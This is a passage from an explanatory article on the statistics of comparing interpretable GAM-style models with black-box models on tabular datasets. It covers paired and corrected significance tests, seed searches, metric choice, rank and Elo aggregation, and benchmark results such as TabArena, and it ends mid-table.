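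Averaging over five folds reduces both standard errors to just under 0.005. Several published leads are smaller than that. On MIMIC-II, the NAE leads XGBoost by 0.003, and ProtoNAM with pairs leads the EBM with pairs by 0.001. On Credit, the NAE leads XGBoost by 0.004.

The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes a particular shape for the distribution of scores. It fits the standard deviations that Xiong and colleagues report on MIMIC-II (0.011 to 0.014) and Credit (0.006 to 0.015) fairly well. For MIMIC-III it gives 0.011, but they report between 0.003 and 0.010. Much of this mismatch could be chance, since five folds give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the true value were 0.010, estimates from five folds would often fall anywhere from 0.004 to 0.017. All the models share the same folds, so their estimates tend to be too low or too high together.

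### Comparing models on the same rows

A standard error of 0.005 for each model does not mean that a gap of 0.003 between them is noise. Models tested on the same patients share much of their luck, as the six models on the easy test set did. Their scores all rose by about 0.02, but the gaps between them changed much less. If two models' scores have standard deviations s_A and s_B and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is

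$$\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho s_A s_B}$$

With ρ near 1, most of the variation cancels out. These invented scores show the effect:

| Fold | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.829 | 0.823 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.835 | 0.831 | 0.004 |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 0.840 ± 0.009 | 0.836 ± 0.009 | 0.004 ± 0.003 |

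Model A scores higher than model B on four folds and ties on the fifth. The differences between their scores on each fold have a standard deviation of 0.0027, whereas two unrelated sets of scores with the same spread would give about 0.013. A results table would show only 0.840 ± 0.009 and 0.836 ± 0.009, and because these ranges mostly overlap, many readers would call the result a tie.

The same idea works row by row when the score is an error rate. Only the rows where exactly one model is right help show which model is better. If there are d such rows and the models are equally good, the difference in their numbers of errors has a standard deviation of about √d. McNemar's test is based on this.

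The test suggests very different levels of support for two of the NBM's other wins over NODE-GAM, both on datasets where the models used the same test rows. On Epsilon, a dataset from a 2008 competition, the NBM's error rate is 0.1038 and NODE-GAM's is 0.1040, a difference of 20 errors in 100,000 test rows. That difference would reach two standard deviations only if exactly one model was right on no more than 100 rows, and two differently built GAMs almost certainly disagree more often than that.

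On Click, a dataset about online advertising, the error rates are 0.3312 and 0.3342, a difference of 300 errors in 100,000 rows. That difference would be two standard deviations even if one model was right and the other wrong on 22,500 rows, so the NBM's win here is much more likely to be real than its win on Epsilon. Radenovic and colleagues describe the NBM's wins as marginal, but their count of seven wins out of eight gives Epsilon and Click equal weight.

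### Folds that share training rows

A paired t-test checks whether the average difference is large compared with its standard error. In the invented example, the usual standard error is 0.0027/√5, or 0.0012, and the average difference is 3.3 times as large. The usual threshold with five folds is 2.8, so the difference would count as statistically significant in model A's favor.

This calculation treats the five differences as independent, but they are not. Each training set contains four of the five folds, so any two training sets share three folds. If model A happens to suit the shared rows, its advantage will show up in several of the differences.

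Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction for this overlap. With k results whose differences have a standard deviation of s, the corrected variance of the average is

$$\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2$$

For five folds, 1/k is 0.20. Each test set is a quarter of the size of its training set, so the correction adds 0.25. This raises the factor from 0.20 to 0.45 and makes the standard error 1.5 times as large. In the example, the standard error becomes 0.0018. The average difference is now only 2.2 times its standard error, which is below the threshold, so it is no longer significant. The 95% confidence interval for model A's advantage runs from −0.001 to 0.009.

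Repeating cross-validation helps only up to a point, because every repetition reuses the same patients. Ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, each with a fresh shuffle, give 50 differences and a factor of 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27. The corrected standard error falls from 0.67s to 0.52s. Without the correction it would be 0.14s, which would make the result look far more certain than it is.

The correction is an approximation that Nadeau and Bengio derived for repeated random splits and researchers later applied to cross-validation. A corrected test is still more reliable than an uncorrected one, which too often indicates a difference where there is none.

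Either test needs the differences in individual folds, but the tables in the GAM papers give only averages and standard deviations, so some of their conclusions are hard to check. Chang and colleagues conclude that their four GAMs perform similarly, and point out that the differences are often smaller than the standard deviation. On MIMIC-II, for instance, the EBM scored 83.5% and splines 82.5%, each with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. With the correction, that one-point gap would be significant only if the two models' scores had a correlation above about 0.88 across folds. The correlation between models tested on the same folds could easily be higher or lower than that. Publishing each model's five fold scores in a small appendix table would settle the question.

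### Searching over seeds

Chang and colleagues included the seed in their random hyperparameter search, with values from 1 to 100. The best settings they list for NODE-GAM include seed 99 on MIMIC-II, 97 on MIMIC-III and 87 on Credit.

A tree depth of 4 may suit a dataset for a reason, such as the complexity of its patterns, but a seed only determines a particular set of random choices. If seed 99 did best in a search, it either scored well on the validation rows by chance or happened to produce a slightly better network. Neither advantage would carry over to a hospital that retrained the model on its own patients.

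The size of this advantage depends on how much scores vary with the seed. The best of 100 random draws is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If NODE-GAM varied as much over seeds as the NBM, trying 100 seeds would raise the best validation score by about 0.001 on MIMIC-II and 0.0035 on Credit. The gain on test rows would be smaller, because part of the best seed's advantage is specific to the validation rows. Still, the Credit figure is close to the NAE's lead of 0.004 over XGBoost there, so a search over seeds could matter in a close comparison.

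The actual search was probably milder than this. For NODE, all the listed settings, including the seed (93), are the same on three datasets: MIMIC-III, Income and Support2 (another hospital dataset). This suggests that Chang and colleagues tried each combination of settings with a single random seed, not many. They also searched only on the first fold. In the other four folds, the chosen seed was used with different training rows, so there is little reason to expect it to be lucky again.

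If a search changes the seed and the settings together, and one combination beats another by 0.001, nobody can tell whether the settings or the seed made the difference. Researchers can avoid this by training each set of settings with the same few seeds, choosing the set with the best average validation score, and then testing it with new seeds. They should report the average over all the new seeds, because reporting only the seed with the best test score would be a form of leakage.

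### A tie, or too little data?

Researchers who propose an interpretable model often want to show that it is about as accurate as a black box. A test that finds no significant difference does not show this, because data that are compatible with no difference may also be compatible with a large one. A careless comparison on 300 patients will rarely find a significant difference between two reasonable models.

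To show that two models are equivalent, researchers have to choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, before they see the results. They then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within it. If model A in the invented example were a black box and model B a GAM, the interval for the GAM's loss would run from −0.001 to 0.009. With a margin of 0.01, the GAM is accurate enough. With a margin of 0.005, the experiment cannot decide. (The standard equivalence test uses a 90% interval, which is slightly narrower.)

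The best basis for a margin is the decision the model will support. Suppose a hospital has the staff to give extra attention to the 500 patients with the highest predicted risk. It could count how many of the patients who later died were on each model's list, then decide how many fewer it would accept on the list from a model that doctors can read. The margin would then be a number of patients, which doctors can discuss more easily than a difference in AUROC.

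Public benchmarks have no hospital to make that decision. One alternative comes from trials that compare a new drug with an established one, where researchers often require the new drug to keep a certain share of the old one's benefit. For models, the benefit could be the black box's improvement over a linear model. These are the results of requiring an interpretable model to keep 90% of XGBoost's improvement in the table by Xiong and colleagues:

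| | MIMIC-II (AUROC) | Housing (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.796 | 0.735 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.443 |
| XGBoost's improvement | 0.048 | 0.292 |
| Margin (10% of the improvement) | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Loss with the EBM | 0.009 | 0.116 |
| Loss with the NAE | None (0.003 better) | 0.008 |

The EBM's average loss is outside the margin on both datasets, while the NAE's results are inside it. A proper test would also need the confidence intervals, since these are only averages. An author could also exploit the method by preparing the linear baseline poorly, which makes XGBoost's improvement look larger and so widens the margin.

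Showing that two models are equivalent to within a narrow margin takes a lot of data. Suppose both have a true AUROC of 0.84, and the errors in their measured scores have a correlation of 0.95. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the test set would need roughly 1,000 deaths for a 95% interval centred on zero to fit inside ±0.005. If the correlation were 0.80, it would need roughly 4,000, and the whole MIMIC-II table has about 3,000. Both numbers are minimums, since they ignore the variation from retraining and assume a measured difference of exactly zero. MIMIC-II may therefore be too small to show that two very different kinds of model are equivalent to within 0.005, even if they are.

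## Choosing the metric and combining results across datasets

Once the models have made their predictions, researchers have to choose a metric for each dataset and a way to combine the scores into an overall ranking. Either choice can change which model ranks first, even though the predictions stay the same.

### False alarms behind a high AUROC

Only 492 of the 284,807 transactions in the Credit dataset are frauds, so a model that never flags fraud is right 99.83% of the time. This makes accuracy useless as a metric here. Papers usually report AUROC instead, and most models score around 0.98, which sounds close to perfect.

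An AUROC of 0.98 means that, on average, 2% of legitimate transactions rank above a fraud. In a test fold with roughly 100 frauds and 57,000 legitimate transactions, that is 1,140 transactions. Two invented models show how much this average can hide:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the 100 frauds | 90 at the very top, 10 below 11,400 legitimate transactions | All just below 1,140 legitimate transactions |
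| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| False alarms before finding 90 frauds | 0 | 1,140 |
| Precision at that point | 100% | 7% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.90 | 0.04 |

Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent transactions that the model flags. The precision-recall curve shows precision at each level of recall. Real models would rarely differ this much, but a bank's investigators would notice a much smaller difference that AUROC might not show.

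The area under the precision-recall curve depends on how common positive cases are, so its values are not comparable across datasets. Random guessing scores about 0.002 on Credit and 0.12 on MIMIC-II, but it always has an AUROC of 0.5. If a bank can check only 100 transactions a day, the number of frauds in each model's top 100 is more useful than either metric.

It is not always clear whether a paper reports the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) or under the precision-recall curve. The table in the NAM paper almost certainly contains AUROCs, although Agarwal and colleagues state twice that they used the area under the precision-recall curve because their datasets are unbalanced. Their Credit scores run from 0.956 for a decision tree to 0.981 for XGBoost. Nori and colleagues, who reported AUROC for card fraud, also got 0.981 for XGBoost, and their EBM scored 0.975, against 0.976 in the NAM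 paper. The NAM paper's XGBoost score on MIMIC-II, 0.844, also equals the one that Chang and colleagues label simply "AUC". If the NAM paper's scores are AUROCs, the NAM's lead of 0.004 over the EBM on Credit is very weak evidence about which model would raise fewer false alarms.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome happens. For example, among patients given a 10% risk of death by a calibrated model, about 10% die. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Doubling every patient's predicted risk, for example from 10% to 20% or from 30% to 60%, would not change the AUROC.

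A hospital that gives extra attention to the 500 patients at highest risk needs only a ranking of patients by risk. But doctors often use a risk score as a probability, for example when they weigh the risk of death against the risk of an operation. A score that is twice as high as it should be could lead them to operate on patients who would have been safer without surgery.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), does take this into account. Suppose 100 of 1,000 similar patients die. A model that gives all 1,000 a 10% risk has a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. A model that gives them all a 20% risk has a score of 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.10, which is worse. Calibration is not enough by itself, however, because a model that gave every patient in MIMIC-II the average risk of 12.25% would be perfectly calibrated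 overall but could not tell patients apart.

Researchers can often correct poor calibration by fitting a simple adjustment to the validation rows, commonly one that multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. A GAM is still a GAM after this adjustment, which only scales all its curves by the same factor and shifts its constant. Researchers could therefore calibrate every model in a comparison the same way and report the Brier score beside the AUROC.

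### Average rank, normalized score and Elo

Averaging raw scores over datasets rarely makes sense. On Bikeshare, RMSEs range from 36 to 101 rentals, while on Wine they range from 0.61 to 0.75 quality points, so an average would mostly reflect Bikeshare. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) also notes that one extreme result can outweigh ordinary results on all the other datasets. Researchers therefore usually put the scores on a common scale before averaging them.

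On each dataset, the best model gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2 and so on, with tied models each getting the average of their places. A model's **average rank** is the mean of its ranks across the datasets, and lower is better.

**Normalized score** assigns 1 to the best model on each dataset and 0 to the worst, and scales the others linearly between them. The benchmark paper *TabArena* (2025) assigns 0 to the median model instead, which makes the scale less sensitive to a single terrible model.

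**Elo**, a rating system from chess, treats each dataset as a match between every pair of models. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), TabArena sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000 points and resamples the results 200 times to estimate the uncertainty. TabArena fits all the ratings together. If every model has a score on every dataset, this orders the models the same way as average rank, because both depend only on how often each model beats the others.

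Neither average rank nor Elo reflects the size of a win, so *TabICLv2* (2026) relies mainly on improvability, the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's. When scores are near the maximum, a small difference in score can produce a large improvability. On Credit, the EBM's AUROC of 97.4% is only 1.2 points below the best. But TabArena defines error as one minus AUROC, so the errors are 2.6% and 1.4%, and the EBM's improvability is 46%.

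### An upside-down dataset

Chang and colleagues report both average rank and normalized score for their eight medium-sized datasets. Among the four GAMs in the table, splines have the best average rank, 5.3, but the worst normalized score, 0.464.

Part of this contradiction comes from a mistake in how the summary figures treat Wine. Wine's score is an RMSE, so lower is better, but the summary figures match the individual scores only if the highest error counts as the best. With Wine reversed in this way, all nine average ranks and all nine normalized scores match exactly. The table below compares the printed figures with the correct ones.

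| Model | Average rank, printed | Average rank, corrected | Normalized score, printed | Normalized score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NODE-GAM | 5.8 | 6.3 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| Single curves from NODE-GA2M | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.471 | 0.435 |
| EBM | 5.9 | 6.1 | 0.503 | 0.468 |
| Splines | 5.3 | 6.1 | 0.464 | 0.393 |
| NODE-GA2M | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.808 | 0.826 |
| EBM with pairs | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.812 | 0.847 |
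| NODE | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.737 | 0.808 |
| XGBoost | 3.9 | 4.9 | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Random forest | 6.6 | 5.6 | 0.301 | 0.426 |

After the correction, the two GA2Ms still rank best, so the paper's main conclusion about them holds. But NODE replaces XGBoost as the best black box, and the random forest, which was last on both printed measures, now has a better average rank than all four GAMs. Readers can find and fix the mistake only because the paper also reports every model's score on every dataset.

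### How splines can be both best and worst

After the correction, splines still tie with the EBM for the best average rank among the four GAMs but have the worst normalized score. Comparing them with NODE-GAM, which has the best normalized score, shows why. A plus sign means splines did better.

| Dataset | NODE-GAM | Splines | Difference in rank | Difference in normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
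| Churn (AUROC) | 84.9 | 85.1 | +4.5 | +0.09 |
| Bikeshare (RMSE) | 100.7 | 99.8 | +2.5 | +0.01 |
| Credit (AUROC) | 98.1 | 98.2 | +2 | +0.03 |
| Support2 (AUROC) | 81.5 | 81.5 | 0 | 0 |
| MIMIC-III (AUROC) | 81.4 | 81.2 | −1 | −0.06 |
| Wine (RMSE) | 0.71 | 0.72 | −1 | −0.07 |
| MIMIC-II (AUROC) | 83.2 | 82.5 | −1 | −0.24 |
| Income (AUROC) | 92.7 | 91.8 | −4 | −0.45 |
| Total | | | +2 | −0.69 |

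Splines win narrowly on three datasets, but the scores there are so close together that a tiny lead puts them several places ahead in the ranking. On Churn, which is about customers leaving a telephone company, a lead of 0.2 points of AUROC puts them 4.5 places ahead. On MIMIC-II, splines are 0.7 points behind but only one place lower, because no other model scores between the two. The normalized score gives the losses on MIMIC-II and Income much more weight than the three wins.

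A user who wants a model that is usually slightly ahead might accept the ranks, while one who wants to avoid a large loss should prefer the normalized scores. However, most of the narrow wins are smaller than the variation between folds, so differences that may be due to chance move a model several places in the ranking.

The choice often matters less when there are more datasets and the models differ more clearly. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for tabular foundation models, compared a rank-based method with one that averages standardized scores and found an average correlation of about 0.97 between them. Models near the top or bottom of a long list may keep their positions under any reasonable measure, but the GAMs in Chang and colleagues' table are too close together for their order to be that stable.

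### Adding and removing competitors

Both measures also depend on which other models are in the table. Splines beat the EBM on four datasets, lose on three and tie on one, so they have the better average rank when only these two models are compared. Among the four GAMs, the EBM has the better average rank, 2.3 to the splines' 2.5. With all nine models, they tie at 6.1. Their scores are the same in all three comparisons, but the gap between their average ranks changes because other models score between them on some datasets and not others.

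The worst model affects normalized scores most because it sets the zero point. On Income, where the random forest is last with an AUROC of 90.8%, NODE-GAM has a normalized score of 0.95 and splines 0.50. If a weak model with an AUROC of 82.8% were added, NODE-GAM and splines would score 0.99 and 0.90, and Income would barely affect the overall difference between them. If the random forest were removed instead, they would score 0.90 and 0.

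Dropping the random forest from the comparison on all eight datasets, as some later papers did, increases NODE-GA2M's lead over NODE from 0.02 to 0.13. A reader might see a lead of 0.02 as a tie and a lead of 0.13 as a clear win for the interpretable model.

Elo ratings have the same weakness. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that the ratings of existing models can shift whenever someone adds a new one, so it compares each new model's rating with the baseline's rating from the same fit. It compares 68 entries, many of them default, tuned and ensembled versions of the same model.

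*RamanBench* (2026), which tests models that analyse substances from the light they scatter, checked whether large model families gain an advantage by having more entries. When only the best member of each family competed, a linear model replaced ReZeroNet in fifth place for classification. Merging related prediction tasks into larger groups changed the middle and lower rankings more than the top ones. A similar check on Chang and colleagues' table would count the two MIMIC datasets as one.

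Researchers must also decide how to score a model that has no result on a dataset. In the NODE-GAM paper, splines ran out of memory on five of the six large datasets, and the EBM could not run on one. Leaving those datasets out hides a limitation of the models, but counting them as losses mixes accuracy with computing needs. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of 94 biomedical datasets, handles missing results in two ways. In its statistical tests, a model without a complete result on a dataset ties with the worst model on that dataset. For its main Elo ratings, it fills 59 gaps with the score of a default random forest.

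### Which datasets to include

The random forest is the best of the nine models on MIMIC-II and Wine but last on four of the other six datasets. Among the 56 possible sets of three datasets, the forest ranks first on average in two and last without a tie in 12. An author who tested only three datasets could therefore honestly report that the forest was the most accurate model or the least accurate, depending on the three chosen.

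The accuracy lost by choosing a GAM varies in the same way. On Churn, splines are the best model and no black box beats any GAM. On Bikeshare, every GAM has more than twice the error of NODE. A paper's conclusion about whether interpretability reduces accuracy would therefore depend on how many of its datasets resemble Churn and how many resemble Bikeshare.

This can happen without cheating, because authors may choose familiar datasets or stop looking once they have a few on which the new model does well. They lose most of that freedom if they choose the datasets before training any model, using a stated rule such as "all the yes-or-no tasks in this collection with at least 5,000 rows".

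### What eight datasets can establish

Demšar proposed tests that treat each dataset as one observation. The simplest is the sign test, which calculates how likely a given number of wins is to occur by chance. NODE-GA2M beats XGBoost on six of the eight datasets. If the two models were equally good, one or the other would win at least six of the eight about 29% of the time, so this is weak evidence that NODE-GA2M is better.

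Six wins out of six would be significant at the usual 5% level. With eight datasets, a model needs to win on all eight, because an exact calculation gives a probability of 7% for seven wins, although Demšar's table lists seven as enough. The NBM beat NODE-GAM on seven of eight, which is just short of significance, and the comparison is weaker still because the two models did not always have the same test rows.

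For comparing two models, Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives larger differences more weight. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks of the wins and losses separately. NODE-GA2M beats XGBoost on five of the six datasets with AUROCs and loses on Income. The rank sums are 16 for the wins and 5 for the loss. With only six datasets, the result is significant only if the smaller sum is 0, so one loss of any size rules out significance.

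For several models, the Friedman test first checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test looks for pairs whose average ranks differ by at least the critical difference:

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Here k is the number of models, N is the number of datasets, and q is a value that increases with k to correct for the number of pairs compared. For nine models, q is 3.102 at the 5% level, so with eight datasets the critical difference is 3.102 × √(90/48), or about 4.25 ranks.

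The largest gap between the corrected average ranks in Chang and colleagues' table is 3.4. The Friedman test is significant, which suggests that some of the nine models differ, but the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between any pair. Comparing only NODE-GA2M with each of the others lowers the threshold to 3.7, which is still above the largest gap. Detecting a gap of one rank between any two of nine models would take about 145 datasets. García and Herrera (2008) describe more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs, but any procedure has little power with only eight datasets.

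A critical-difference diagram places models along a line by average rank and uses a thick bar to join those whose differences are not significant. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, used such diagrams to support a network that generates a separate linear model for each row. Its performance did not differ significantly from that of CatBoost or an ordinary neural network of the same design, and they described its explanations as a "free lunch". But one of their diagrams compares six models on only 18 datasets, which makes the critical difference about 1.8 ranks. The interpretable model could have been well over one rank behind CatBoost on average and still have been joined to it by a bar. Their other diagram is better evidence because it covers 35 datasets.

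### The case against rank tests

The main criticism is that whether two models are judged significantly different depends on which other models are in the diagram. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, constructed an example with 20 datasets. Model A has an accuracy of 50% on the first ten and 80% on the rest, while model B has the reverse. Their average accuracy is the same, and a direct test shows no significant difference. When three more models are added to the comparison, the average ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, just above the critical difference of about 1.4, so B counts as significantly better. This happens because all three extra models rank between B and A on the datasets where B does well, but on the datasets where A does well, two of them beat both A and B and the third beats neither.

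The same thing happened with real results on 54 datasets. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of naive Bayes, a simple classifier, alongside every possible pair of five other models. The difference between the two versions was significant with seven of the ten pairs. Benavoli and colleagues also point out that researchers can make a new model look better by including weaker versions of it. When the new model beats an old one, the weaker versions often beat it too, which lowers the old model's rank further. When the new model loses, it still ranks above its own weaker versions.

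They recommend comparing each pair of models with the sign test or the Wilcoxon test and correcting for the number of tests. The Wilcoxon test on the naive Bayes pair gives a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which other models are in the comparison.

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, showed that this does not fully solve the problem. Many diagrams now use Wilcoxon tests but still order the models by average rank, and the correction depends on which other comparisons are in the set. The researchers reversed the order of two leading time-series classification methods, and made the difference between them significant, by swapping one artificially weakened model for another. They propose replacing the diagram with a matrix of pairwise comparisons, in which the result for any two models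 does not depend on which others are included.

Normalizing the scores first can make the comparison between two models depend on the other models again. *TabBioMed* applies Wilcoxon tests to scores scaled between the best and worst of its 21 models. Adding a very weak model could therefore shrink the differences on some datasets more than on others, changing how the differences rank by size and so the test result. Using the percentage difference between the two models' errors would avoid this, because it doesn't depend on any other model.

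## How large the accuracy gap is in broader comparisons

Studies with more datasets and stricter rules find fairly consistently that a modern GAM or GA2M is much more accurate than a linear model on most datasets, and somewhat less accurate than the best black boxes. It does as well as any model on a few datasets and is far less accurate on others. The size of the average gap depends heavily on how much the models are tuned and which black boxes are included.

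### GAMs against common models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 public datasets. They used cross-validation and an extensive hyperparameter search, with 68,500 runs in total, or about 245 for each model on each dataset. This avoided the problem of testing baselines such as XGBoost with only two or three fixed settings. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. Members of the same group had reached that conclusion in an earlier study of five GAMs and six other models. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of that earlier study.

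The word "strict" makes this a modest claim. A strict trade-off would mean that the more interpretable model is always less accurate, so a few datasets on which a GAM ties or wins are enough to refute it. GAMs could still lose a point or two of AUROC on average. The comparison could also easily miss real differences, because with 14 models and twenty datasets, two models' average ranks must differ by about 4.4 to be significantly different under the Nemenyi test.

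A review of published comparisons on 430 datasets reported that the accuracy gap between GAMs and neural networks had closed. Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, accepts the general point but notes that the networks in the review had a median of only 21 parameters. A network with three inputs and four hidden units has 21 parameters. Matching the accuracy of such small networks is weak evidence about how GAMs compare with modern black boxes. The review also did not cover the EBM or the NAM.

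Billa and colleagues ran the largest study of interpretable models, with 137 regression datasets and 79 yes-or-no classification datasets. They tested nine methods on the first group and seven on the second. Four methods, including the EBM, can do both tasks and are counted twice in the study's total of sixteen. They used four-fold cross-validation and tuned the hyperparameters, which took more than 700,000 training runs. They removed artificial datasets, many of which came from exact physics equations that would have favoured symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit the data.

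On regression tasks, the methods ranked in a fairly consistent order, with the EBM and symbolic regression at the top. Billa and colleagues could also predict which of two methods would do better from properties of the dataset, such as how linear its patterns were. On classification tasks, the ranking was not stable, and the same kind of prediction failed. Someone choosing an interpretable classifier therefore has little choice but to try several.

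The study ranks interpretable models only against one another, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using one instead of a black box. If the EBM has the lowest error on a dataset, XGBoost might have had the same error or half of it. The contrast between regression and classification is still useful, because it reappears in comparisons that include black-box models.

### The EBM in TabArena

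The 2025 benchmark *TabArena* includes the EBM alongside many black-box models, so it measures the gap directly. Its developers examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They excluded duplicates, tables with leaks that could not be reversed, artificial data, and tasks for which a random split would be wrong. The 51 datasets have between 500 and 250,000 training rows.

They ran most models with default settings and with 200 random combinations of hyperparameters, and used eight-fold cross-validation within each training set to choose among these settings. For each model, they also built an ensemble that takes a weighted average of the predictions from several of its settings. The Elo ratings below cover all 51 datasets. RealMLP is a neural network.

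| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |

With default settings, the EBM matches LightGBM and is close to XGBoost. A paper that used defaults for those three models could truthfully report that interpretability reduced accuracy very little. Tuning raises LightGBM's rating by 244 points and the EBM's by only 34. After tuning and ensembling, LightGBM leads the EBM by 240 points, so it would be expected to win on about 80% of datasets. CatBoost, however, is far ahead of the EBM even without tuning.

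The default EBM and default LightGBM have almost equal Elo ratings, but average improvability, for which lower is better, is 16.0% for the EBM and 13.3% for LightGBM. So the EBM wins about as often as LightGBM but loses by larger margins. The EBM's performance is also more uneven, as it is the best of all the entries on one dataset, while default LightGBM is never the best.

Lennart Purucker's *New LBs*, a set of leaderboard files from the benchmark, separates the 38 classification datasets from the 13 regression datasets. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, adds that 30 of the 38 have a yes-or-no target. These are the results after tuning and ensembling:

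| Model | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Improvability, classification | Improvability, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1552 | 1766 | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| LightGBM | 1537 | 1609 | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| XGBoost | 1452 | 1496 | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| EBM | 1356 | 1136 | 14.9% | 13.7% |
| Random forest | 1214 | 1203 | 16.6% | 10.9% |
| Linear | 998 | 489 | 29.2% | 35.4% |

On classification, the EBM trails LightGBM by 181 rating points, which gives it an expected win rate of about 26%. On regression it trails by 473 points, for an expected win rate of about 6%, and even the random forest is rated higher. With default settings, the EBM beats LightGBM on classification, by 1265 to 1198, but loses on regression, by 1034 to 1264. Thirteen datasets is a small sample, and the regression ratings are uncertain by about 50 points in either direction, but the 473-point gap is much larger than that.

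The typical loss on classification is small in absolute terms. On the median dataset, the best of the 45 entries has an error 8.2% lower than the EBM's and 5.1% lower than LightGBM's. If the best entry had an AUROC of 0.850, the EBM's would be about 0.837 and LightGBM's about 0.842. The averages, 14.9% and 9.8%, are much higher than the medians, so a minority of datasets with large gaps must account for much of the difference between the averages and medians.

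On both kinds of task, the EBM closes very roughly three-quarters of the gap in improvability between the linear model and LightGBM. This is a large gain for a readable model. The EBM would still fail the test of keeping 90% of the black box's improvement over a linear model, though averages of percentages are too crude to apply that test formally.

Some details of the benchmark favour the EBM. The EBM's developers helped choose its search ranges, and its training continued past the one-hour limit on each setting, while other models had to stop there. Other details count against the EBM. The models received the original columns without derived features, which probably help a GAM most. Some of the benchmark's developers also designed competing models, including RealMLP, but none designed the EBM.

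The results tables give no measure of complexity, so a reader can't tell how many pair terms the EBM used.

### Newer black boxes

The developers keep adding models to the leaderboard. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reprints the version online on June 10, 2026. In that version, the tuned and ensembled EBM was rated 1272, compared with 1433 for LightGBM and 1375 for XGBoost. The best single model was TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, which was rated 1673 with default settings.

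The EBM was therefore 161 points behind LightGBM, compared with 240 a year earlier. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the EBM had improved, because ratings also change when new models join, and CatBoost and XGBoost had each lost about 70 points. The EBM's listed training time is different, however, which suggests that somebody had rerun it.

Codesota describes the 161 points as what a user gives up for full interpretability, but the gap depends on the choice of black box. Against TabPFN-3 it is 401 points, which means that the EBM should win on only about one dataset in eleven. A hospital that can't run a foundation model, perhaps because it lacks suitable hardware, may care more about the 161-point gap.

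*Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets, some of which called for splits by date or by group. The researchers came from several universities and from Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN. Foundation models significantly outperformed every other kind of model on 50% of the datasets, and at least one foundation model matched the best of the others on a further 20%. They did worse on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on grouped splits, such as predictions for hospitals absent from the training data. Time-based splits and large numbers of columns made no significant difference once the researchers had controlled for the number of rows and grouping.

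The study does not measure the gap for GAMs, because the only interpretable model among the 11 was a linear one. The results do suggest that a tree-based baseline understates black-box accuracy on tables with fewer than 50,000 rows, where foundation models are strongest. Housing, Income and both MIMIC tables are in that range.

In October 2026, the technology research firm AIMultiple updated a test that compares models by their average AUROC on 19 datasets. On tables with 1,001 to 10,000 rows and both numeric and categorical columns, the foundation model LimiX-2 averaged 85.5% and CatBoost, the best of the older models, averaged 83.4%. On the smallest tables with only numeric columns, logistic regression averaged 91.2%, 2.5 points below LimiX-2. On the smallest tables that also had categorical columns, it averaged only 77.5%. Some of that difference could come from how the firm encoded the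 categories. Each average also covers very few datasets, because the 19 are split into six groups, one of which contains a single dataset.

### Clinical prediction

Medicine has a longer record of such comparisons, mostly with logistic regression as the interpretable model. The best-known review, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (Christodoulou et al., 2019), covers 71 studies with 282 comparisons between logistic regression and methods such as random forests, neural networks and single classification trees.

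They judged whether each comparison was at risk of bias, for example because the researchers had validated the models improperly or had given the two kinds of model different predictors. They then averaged the differences on the scale of log(A/(1 − A)), where A is the AUROC:

| Risk of bias | Comparisons | Average advantage of machine learning | 95% confidence interval |
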